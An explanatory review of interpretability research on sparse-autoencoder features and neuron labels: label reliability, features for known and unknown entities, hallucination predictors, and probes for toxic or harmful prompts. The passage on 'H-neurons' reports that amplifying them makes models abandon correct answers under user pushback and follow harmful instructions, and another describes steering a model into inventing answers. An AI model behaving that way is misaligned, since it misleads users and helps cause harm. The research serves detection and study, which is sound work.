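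Averages over many features were much steadier. A reported mean of 0.7 may therefore be fairly trustworthy for the whole SAE, even though another sample could produce an almost entirely different list of its ten best-labelled features. This instability matters because researchers often pick individual features for steering or closer study. For Pythia-160M, the random sample explained 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the type of SAE explained less than 7%. Some differences between text collections are legitimate, since a feature for programming may rarely activate on Wikipedia, but the rankings also changed between two collections of general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend checking stability before comparing SAEs, and reporting the texts, samples and models used.

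### What a high score can hide

Huang and colleagues took 300 of the GPT-2 XL labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put them into sentences. They also collected sentences in which the neuron activated, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fit the label. Average coverage was 64% and average purity 50%. (They call these precision and recall, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. Someone who treats the neuron as a detector of the concept would swap the names.)

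A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, labelled "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities", activated on "themselves" but not on "herself", so its label was also wrong, even though reflexive pronouns are a standard grammatical category.

Simulation missed these errors because it used only ten excerpts for each neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues show how little the random ones help, and the same reasoning applies to our invented label. If 1% of random excerpts mention a month outside a date, the chance that five excerpts include at least one is

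$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

so the error would go unnoticed about 95 times in 100. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also reports much lower scores when the test uses only random excerpts, though SAE features still scored better than the alternatives.

Huang and colleagues may have been too strict, because they counted any activation above zero, whereas Bills and colleagues wanted their labels to explain a neuron's strongest activations. A label can describe the strong activations correctly even if it is wrong about the weak ones. This defence of the labels works better for purity than for coverage, because a neuron for days of the week should respond to Thursday at least weakly.

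The causal results were worse. In one kind of task, the model completes "The year after 2023 is". Huang and colleagues replaced the values of chosen neurons with the values they take when the prompt mentions 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the answer should become 2001. They tried this with neurons whose labels were about numbers, verbs, times or places, starting with the highest-scoring labels. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as random ones, though those with labels about numbers did somewhat better.

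They couldn't find a task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the way its label implied. The labels were part of the problem, since neurons chosen only because their activations tracked the relevant words had far more effect than neurons chosen by label. Single neurons may also be the wrong unit, since a concept may be spread over hundreds of them.

SAE features give better causal results, at least when researchers select them by their output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated from the model's weights which tokens each feature promotes, rather than having a model describe the features. They then selected features whose top tokens were closely related, such as "frozen", "freezing" and "ice". About a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-9B qualified under their thresholds. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model,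 ablating one of these features changed the score of its top token more than ablating a comparison feature did. This confirms that the selected features affect the tokens predicted from the weights, but a list of tokens is narrower than a written label, and most features didn't qualify.

### Accurate labels for an untrained model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good labels require a model that has learned anything. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the activations of the original and randomized models, then had Llama-3.1-70B label 100 features from each SAE and judge the labels by fuzzing.

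The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, and the gap was wider in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that "March" had a different vector each time. Scores in this control fell almost to chance.

The control suggests why the random models did so well. Random weights scramble the vector for "March" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still find a feature for that word. The label "the word March" is then accurate, but it isn't evidence that the model learned anything about months. Part-of-speech labels have the same weakness when a word's usual tag is enough to get them right.

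As a repair, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If feature $i$ gives a share $p_t$ of its total activation to token $t$, its entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "March" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to all twelve months has an entropy of about 3.6 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't grow with depth in the same way. Low entropy is a good reason to suspect that a feature with an impressive label responds only to a particular word. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, since the noise control had high entropy too. Heap and colleagues stress that their result concerns average scores, and that SAEs of trained models may well find things that SAEs of randomised models can't.

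Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In their best-performing baseline, each feature started with a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. Labels for this baseline's features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for a normal SAE, and the features were just as good for editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

Those numbers are weaker evidence against SAEs than they look, because the baseline is not fully random. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the start, so training can still change it considerably. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, which is still high for random directions. A high label score is therefore weak evidence for the particular directions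 an SAE has learned, and new methods should report how much they improve on such baselines.

Some newer scores do separate trained SAEs from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, matches features with concepts already annotated in the images. The matching scores drop clearly for untrained SAEs and for random activations, but the method returns to a closed set of concepts. Benchmarks that avoid written labels also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures and that others are noisier than people had assumed.

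### Features that change with the random seed

A label may also describe a feature that the SAE would not have learned if it had started from different random numbers. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same Pythia-160M activations, in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 42% of the features were shared. In a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

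Shared features had better labels on average, but some unshared ones scored very well. The feature labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" got a detection score of 0.87, although its partner in the other SAE was almost unrelated. None of the label tests would reveal this mismatch, since each concerns one feature in one SAE. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that we shouldn't read its features as the definitive list of what the model uses.

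SAEs shared more features across runs when they had smaller dictionaries or were trained with an older method that penalises total activation. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with half as many features as the Pythia SAEs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in hardly any.

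Stable features also mattered much more for reconstructing activations and predicting the next token, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being less active. Unstable features usually responded to small details of spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of labels for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. Labels for stable features also more often mentioned syntactic roles and broad groups of meaning. The features that recur across seeds may therefore fit linguistic categories better than a random sample of SAE features would suggest.

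Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features differed individually between runs but together covered much the same region of activation space, so they aren't pure noise. Similarly, two people can describe the same positions on a map using different directions, one using north and east, the other north-east and north-west. The finding suggests that some labels should apply to a group of directions. The researchers also built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often across runs. These were more stable and reconstructed the activations almost as well as before.

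### Looking for counterexamples

Random texts that don't activate a feature make a weak test of its label because they rarely resemble the texts that do. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead searched for non-activating sentences similar to the activating ones. For our label, that search should find sentences like "It rains a lot in March". Such sentences exposed labels that were too broad, a flaw that ordinary tests tend to miss. To fix these labels, Ma et al. divided each one into components and revised it step by step in a tree, so that the description of a feature with several meanings could branch.

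Close counterexamples are especially useful for testing labels about abstract behaviour. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that researchers might label "reasoning" because they are more active when a model works through a problem. One test inserts tokens associated with these features into other text. If a few words like "therefore" are enough to activate a feature, it probably tracks the vocabulary of reasoning. They also had a language model write counterexamples, and concluded that SAEs can favour simple cues that accompany reasoning over the reasoning itself. In the conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, steering with the features barely changed benchmark results.

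Even a label that passes tests with close counterexamples may fail to distinguish its feature from others. McCann (2026) points out in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that many different features can have the same explanation. If one feature responds to months in dates, another to months in weather reports and a third to all months, a describer may call each of them "months of the year". Texts that activate one of these features but not the others would make good distractors.

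If a researcher runs causal tests with a 5% false-positive rate on 100,000 features that do nothing, about 5,000 of them will pass. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera proposes a procedure for ablation tests that limits the proportion of false discoveries among the accepted features. It also lets researchers stop at any sample size without making false positives more likely.

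### When the describer and the judge think alike

Most of these tests are partly circular, because a language model writes the label and a language model, often the same one, judges it. Korznikov and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both jobs, and Heap and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B.

The test isn't entirely circular, because the activations come from the model being studied. If a label has nothing to do with when a unit activates, two similar language models can't give it a high detection score just by agreeing with each other. Their agreement is a greater risk when the label is vague. Huang and colleagues found "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-2 labels, including "mentions of pizza and related food items". If the describer uses that label for cheese and tomatoes, and the judge interprets it the same way, the score will be good. A person might include all Italian food and predict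 the activations badly. Feldhus and Kopf also worry that a high score may reflect the judge's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the label.

The test becomes more circular when a language model also chooses or writes the test texts. The model may write obvious examples of a month but none outside a date. Even Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for their test examples, although they checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

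Shared weaknesses can also make a correct label score poorly. Language models don't have direct access to the letters in a token, so a judge may misapply the label "words whose third letter is r" even if it is accurate. Huang and colleagues had this problem with spelling labels and checked them with a short program instead. If describers favour topics, as ChatGPT did with BERT's clusters, and judges are also better at recognising topics, semantic categories will score higher than formal ones across a whole collection of labels, for reasons that have little to do with the studied model.

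Using a judge from a different model family helps only to the extent that the two models have different biases. A program is a more independent check. Liu and Deng selected their features by calculation, then had Llama-3-70B judge the groups of tokens without being shown the program's results. Agreement was close (average kappa 0.83). This is reassuring for lists of related tokens, but nobody has an equally simple program to check a label such as "expressions of reluctant agreement".

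People can judge the labels instead, since the labels are written for them. But people are slow and often disagree, as the evaluators of ChatGPT's cluster labels did about precision. Human annotators have habits too, and some come from their instructions, such as the advice to put semantics before syntax when labelling BERT's clusters. EleutherAI reports that explanations written by language models resemble those written by people. This is usually good, but it also means a human judge may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the label.

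I would therefore have people spend less time approving labels and more time taking the detection test themselves. They would get a label and a mixture of activating texts and close distractors, without being told which is which, and be scored on how many they classify correctly. This would measure precision instead of relying on people's opinions of it, and it works equally well for labels written by people. Linguistic categories could also be compared with model-written ones on the same test. "Plural noun" has an advantage because a tagger with a known error rate can find thousands of matching texts and distractors. Its disadvantage is that a unit may respond to only a small part of what the tag covers, which the coverage score would show.

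## Which categories describe a model making up a fact?

The questions "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" have the same linguistic description. The name in each is a pair of singular proper nouns, follows "the player" and refers to a person. But a chatbot should answer the first question and decline the second, because Wilson Brown is an invented player. Giving him a birth date would be a hallucination, the usual term for a plausible statement that is false or unsupported.

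The pair comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), and tags don't distinguish the paper's other pairs either. "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men" both contain a cardinal number, and "Yellow Submarine" and "Turquoise Submarine" both contain a colour.

Separating these pairs with a list of famous names would require a different list for each model. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) measures agreement between two models by dividing the number of items labeled known for both by the number labeled known for at least one. Between models from different families, this overlap was only 0.16 to 0.61. For unknown items it was 0.75 to 0.91, but that is just 0.07 to 0.29 above chance, because every model failed on most of the items. Whether an item is "known" therefore depends on the model as well as the text, so an annotator who sees only the text can't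 determine it.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for this distinction in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work in Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked each model for recorded facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Some labels will be wrong, since a model can get two facts right by guessing.

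They then recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each name. For feature $j$ and entity type $t$, the score for detecting unknown entities is

$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}$$

where each $f$ is the fraction of names on which the feature is active. The score for known entities has the opposite sign. To find a feature that works for all four types, they chose the one whose lowest score was highest:

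$$j^* = \arg\max_j \, \min_t \, s_{j,t}$$

A feature that scores 0.9 for players, films and songs but 0.1 for cities would rank below one that scores 0.5 for all four. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers.

As a check, they tried 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of them in the smaller Gemma, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama. The known-entity feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The unknown-entity feature was active more often, as expected, but it missed nearly half the songs in both Gemma models. Some of the titles may have been familiar phrases or the names of older songs.

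Famous names are also easier to predict than obscure ones. After "LeBron", the next word is almost certainly "James", so the features might only track how predictable a token is. Ferrando and colleagues rejected this explanation because the correlation between a feature's activation and the token's probability never exceeded 0.07. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the features are active on so few tokens. Suppose a feature is on for 0.6% of tokens, and those tokens are a full standard deviation more predictable than average. The correlation would still be only about

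$$\sqrt{0.006 \times 0.994} \approx 0.08$$

The known-entity feature in the smaller Gemma had a correlation of 0.067, so predictability could explain much of it. The unknown-entity feature is more convincing because its correlation was almost exactly zero.

### Making a model decline, or invent

To test whether the features affect the model's behavior, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 100 questions about unknown entities and counted how often it declined to answer for lack of information. They steered the model by adding $\alpha$ times a feature's direction to the activations at the end of the entity's name and the end of the user's message.

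Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of entity, and made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model answer the question about Wilson Brown with a made-up answer instead of declining, but it reduced refusals only slightly over the whole set. In Llama it didn't reduce them at all.

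The steering is strong enough that it may work by a route the model doesn't normally take. The chosen values of $\alpha$ were 400 to 550, about twice the length of the activation vector. Without steering, Gemma wrote that a player called Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. At $\alpha = 200$ it said that it had no access to such details, at 500 it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its reply began with a stray fragment of a word. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits the same two features and treats steering and normal use as separate questions.

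A second experiment provides better evidence. Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This edit removes a signal instead of adding an unnaturally large amount of it, although it would also remove other information that shares the direction.

They also found a likely way that the feature affects the answer. In Gemma, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads carry facts about the entity from there to the place where the answer begins. For the player Kawhi Leonard, these later heads promote words such as "Clippers" and "NBA". The later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even for known names, which would make the facts harder to retrieve. In the larger Gemma, however,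 the unknown-entity feature that best separates known from unknown names reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, while the second-ranked feature did so in nine.

All of these Gemma features came from SAEs trained on the base model, which has learned only to predict text. Models learn to decline to answer mostly during later fine-tuning, and Google's developers included examples of declining when they trained Gemma 2 to chat. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning probably reused a distinction that the base model already made. This complicates the idea of a functional category, because the description "active on unfamiliar names" fits the feature in both models, but "makes the model decline" fit only after fine-tuning connected the feature to refusals.

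### A default that familiarity switches off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. For both questions, the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and they also seem to activate by default whenever a name appears. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress this default, and the model answers "Basketball".

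On this account, the model declines to answer about Batkin because nothing about the name switches off its default of declining, so it doesn't have to detect that Batkin is unknown. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical".

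A false answer can arise when the default switches off too easily. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who is less famous. Some of the features for known entities and answers were weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined. The model had recognised Karpathy's name without knowing a paper he wrote, so "known entity" is too coarse a category to explain the error. "Known answer" is closer, but the features the researchers gave that label were among those that misfired.

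Declining to answer is also a compositional behaviour, because it depends on the chat format and the question as well as the name. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although the name was just as unfamiliar. A label for the name alone therefore describes only part of what leads the model to decline.

The circuit is probably incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, whereas the comparable intervention in Gemma almost always worked. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which the researchers took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

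To study questions with a recognised name but an unknown answer, Ferrando and colleagues excluded refusals and compared the features of a chat model, Gemma 2B, just before it gave right and wrong answers. The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.73, meaning it ranked a random wrong answer and a random right answer in the correct order 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In ordinary text, this feature is active on statements that information is missing, such as that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation" or that someone's condition "was not disclosed". So the state that precedes some of the model's errors shares a feature with language about what people don't know. Links like this would make evidential categories useful, and a linguist working from text alone might have labelled the feature "undisclosed information". But the linguist couldn't have learned from the text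 that the feature also helps to predict the model's own mistakes.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that become influential when a model hallucinates. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. On the tokens that contain the answer itself, they measured the size of each neuron's contribution relative to its layer's total output:

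$$c_j = \frac{\lVert a_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert \sum_k a_k w_k \rVert}$$

Here $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ is the direction it adds. They trained a linear classifier on these values with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. These made up 0.001% to 0.035% of the neurons in the six models tested. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for four of the models, with the accuracy for an equal number of random neurons in brackets.

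| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The classifiers were trained only on trivia, so the biomedical results are good evidence of transfer. Results on invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", were excellent for three of these models, but for Llama-3.1-8B they were worse than those from random neurons. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, which again suggests that the signal exists before fine-tuning.

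The name "hallucination neuron" may be too narrow. When Gao and colleagues multiplied these neurons' activations by up to three, models generally became more willing to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons reflect a tendency to comply with the user, and that making up an answer is one example of this tendency.

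Later evidence for a single set of neurons has been weaker. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers in six domains for five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 within their own domain but only 0.563 on a different one. Transfer between law and science was best, at about 0.7. One classifier trained on computer code scored 0.21 on moral questions, far below chance.

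Vaddi and Vaddi infer that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. But they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, and several of their tasks were classifications, such as whether a financial statement is positive or whether code has a security flaw. If a model answers "yes" too often on a yes-or-no task, most of its errors will be "yes" answers. A classifier could then predict errors by detecting "yes", and it would do worse than chance on a task where the model answers "no" too often. The poor transfer between tasks may therefore be weaker evidence about invented facts than the headline figures suggest.

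Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, stayed closer to the original question-answering tasks. In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia, 0.87 on biomedical questions and 0.72 on questions people had typed into a search engine. But 19 of the 22 neurons they selected across the three datasets were strongly correlated with neurons they hadn't selected, and no neuron appeared in all three sets. When two neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty on weights tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. A list of H-neurons is therefore one of many that would predict errors about as well.

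When Cavus and colleagues silenced the neurons, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. They count this as support for a causal role because the change was statistically significant, but if the neurons caused hallucinations, silencing them should have raised accuracy. This may be because they kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any that predict correct answers, while Gao and colleagues kept only those that predict errors. Vaddi and Vaddi found no significant effect when they silenced or amplified the neurons. The evidence that these neurons predict errors is much better than the evidence that they cause them.

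### Flagging invented names as they appear

A probe that reads the whole activation vector doesn't require choosing between correlated neurons. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They had models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity and label it as supported or not. The probe reads each token's activation near the end of the network and estimates the probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because the error may be in only a small part, such as the last digits of a year.

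The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison method, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

| Test | Linear probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Long medical answers (not in training) | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics problems (not in training) | 0.86 | 0.79 |

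The mathematics result is surprising because a solution can be wrong without containing an invented entity. The probe evidently learned something broader than the category its training labels were meant to capture.

The probes are still not reliable enough for serious use. The best version, which also makes small changes to the model's weights, caught 72% of the invented entities in long factual answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the real ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried halting an answer whenever the score passed a threshold, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also lost about half of the correct answers. Some of the probes' apparent errors may come from mistakes in Claude's labels. In a test with planted mistakes, Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly rejected 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

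Probes trained on one model worked almost as well on text written by another, with an AUROC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The gaps in different models' knowledge overlap heavily, which may explain this result, since a name outside the probed model's knowledge was probably outside the writing model's too. The category could therefore still concern a model's own knowledge, even though the probed model is only reading another model's text. The probes did worse on text from larger models, which fits this explanation because a larger model's knowledge may cover real entities that a smaller model's doesn't.

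More flexible probes may do better. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that non-linear probes substantially outperform linear ones at the token level. But a more flexible probe can also learn more from accidental differences in wording, which are common in this area. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) examines two benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. A classifier given only which words each question contained separated the two kinds with a score of 0.94, because the questions came from different sources. Some signal remained in the model's activations after the researchers removed what the words could predict, but they consider it unresolved whether the model has a separate representation of unanswerable questions.

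### Sorting the errors, or the states behind them

Most detailed taxonomies of hallucinations classify the text a model produces. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines 11 types by comparing an output with its instructions, its source material, itself and the facts. Its types include "fabricated entity", which is something that doesn't exist, and "factual recall error", which is a wrong fact that results from failing to recall the right one.

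The second definition mentions a cause inside the model, but the examples don't depend on that cause. Xu and colleagues made them by giving GPT-4o correct texts and asking it to insert errors. The right fact was in GPT-4o's input, so the errors didn't come from failed recall. The categories are still useful for checking and correcting text, and the detector that Xu and colleagues trained chose the right label for 83% of their test cases. The detector did especially badly on factual recall errors, often accepting them as correct because it lacked the relevant knowledge.

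*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) proposes a taxonomy that does refer to internal states. It separates hallucinations with no basis in what the model has learned from those that follow a misleading association. The second kind produces internal states much like those of correct recall, so standard detectors have difficulty detecting it. Karpathy's supposed paper is plausibly an example, since the model associates both the researcher and the paper with deep learning. This limits what "known" and "unknown" can explain, because the features and probes seem to track whether the model has something to retrieve, and what it retrieves can be false.

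The features for known and unknown entities also partly reflect the researchers' categories. The SAE learned these features without labels for which names Gemma knew, but Ferrando and colleagues chose the contrast, searched for features that fit it and named the best matches. Another team could choose a different contrast. Ferrando and colleagues' unknown entities were mostly obscure but real, while *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which uses similar features to make a model forget, contrasts known entities such as "Harry Potter" with synthetic names such as "Jaime Vasquez". The feature for obscure entities may differ from the feature for nonexistent ones.

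A describer model might well have missed the category. Given only the texts that activate the unknown-entity feature, which mention a mix of players, towns and songs, it could reasonably answer "proper names". Adding famous names that don't activate the feature would help. Even then, the correct label, "names that Gemma doesn't recognise", might do poorly on a detection test, because the judge would have to guess which names Gemma recognises. A fair test would give the judge a record of Gemma's right and wrong answers about each name.

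## Which categories describe a model recognising harmful content?

The sentences "You're an idiot", "He called me an idiot" and "I'm such an idiot, I forgot my keys" all contain the insult "idiot". A part-of-speech tagger labels it a singular noun each time, and a filter that reacts to vocabulary, like the one that blocked some of ChatGPT's labels for BERT's clusters, might flag all three sentences. But a moderator would probably remove only "You're an idiot". The second speaker is reporting an insult, perhaps to complain about it, and the third is mocking themselves. Even "You're an idiot" can be affectionate between friends, which nobody can tell from the sentence alone.

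Whether content counts as harmful depends on the combination of target, speaker, intent and context. Linguistics has names for many of these properties, such as second-person pronouns, reported speech, and the speech acts of insulting and complaining. A model might have a unit for the whole combination, or represent the parts separately and combine them only when making a judgement.

High accuracy from a linear classifier can't tell us which. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a sentence contains an insult, let $x_2$ be 1 if it describes the person addressed, and let both be 0 otherwise. The rule

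$$x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$$

flags "You're an idiot", which scores 2. The other two sentences score 1, and so does "You're a genius". The rule picks out the direct insult from two ordinary linguistic properties, without any unit that means "insulting someone".

### Toxicity classifiers built from SAE features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used SAE features to detect toxic comments, harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They took ready-made SAEs for three versions of Google's Gemma 2. Since an SAE produces a separate set of features $f_t$ for each token $t$, they added them up over the text:

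$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{n} f_t$$

They then replaced each total with 1 if it was above 1 and with 0 otherwise, and trained a linear classifier on the result. The classifier's input therefore shows which features were active in the text, but not where. The classifier could confuse "You're kind and he's an idiot" with "You're an idiot and he's kind", unless some features represent who is being insulted.

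The paper reports scores above 0.8 on macro F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the classes. It concludes that SAE features outperform both a word-count classifier and a probe on the model's own activations. For toxicity, though, the advantage over the probe is tiny. In the 9-billion-parameter base model, the best layer scored 0.794 with SAE features and 0.792 with ordinary activations, and in the earliest layer tested, ordinary activations scored higher (0.772 against 0.759). The probe was also at a disadvantage because it used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used every token.

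Transfer between languages is more informative. The table shows F1 scores for the same base model. Gallifant and colleagues also listed the 20 most important features for each language, and the last column gives the approximate number shared with English, calculated from their overlap measure.

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Top-20 features shared with English |
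|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 8 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 7 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 4 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 2 |

The more top features a language shares with English, the better the English classifier works on it. The languages rank the same way in the chat version of the model. Four languages are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the idea that toxicity classifiers rely partly on features that work across languages and partly on local vocabulary. The true overlap may be larger than counted, because these classifiers, like those used to select hallucination neurons, may have been fitted to an arbitrary selection of features that carry the same signal.

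Translating the texts into English left the scores almost unchanged (0.593 for Chinese), so vocabulary probably isn't the whole problem. Translation can lose a comment's tone, and each language's labellers may have had different standards for what is toxic.

Gallifant and colleagues also tested transfer between models, but for factual question answering rather than toxicity. Features from the smallest Gemma predicted whether the 9-billion-parameter chat model would answer correctly about as well as the larger model's own features did. In the same experiment, the most important features from the 9-billion-parameter base model included one labelled "cooking-related terms and ingredients". The label is easy to understand, but it hardly explains why the classifier predicts a correct answer.

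### When a plain linear probe does better

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a harder test, in which they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a prompt harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model refused. Refusals would have been poor labels because models also decline questions about names they don't recognise.

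Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocuous, such as counting its words. The difference between these and harmful prompts is close to the difference between reporting an insult and insulting someone. A classifier can't succeed on these prompts by reacting to harmful wording. Smith and colleagues trained on about 4,000 prompts, then tested on 3,850 from different datasets, with different kinds of disguise and different innocuous instructions.

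A linear probe on the full activation vector was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues offer two explanations. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the probe succeeds by adding up many simpler concepts, or it may be a basic concept that the SAE failed to learn. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector, and it too did worse on the new data than a probe on the original vector. So the SAE discards some relevant information, but that information could be a single concept of harm or pieces of several other concepts.

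Commenting on the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks doubted that the experiment is much evidence about SAEs in particular. Even a perfect SAE might not produce a classifier that generalises better, because relying on a few sensible concepts isn't necessarily the best way to classify new examples. Another commenter suggested that the model might have a category that differs slightly from the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. A feature for the model's category would then score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though the feature would describe the model better. The commenter proposed predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a fairer test of whether the category is one the model uses, though less useful to a moderator applying a fixed policy.

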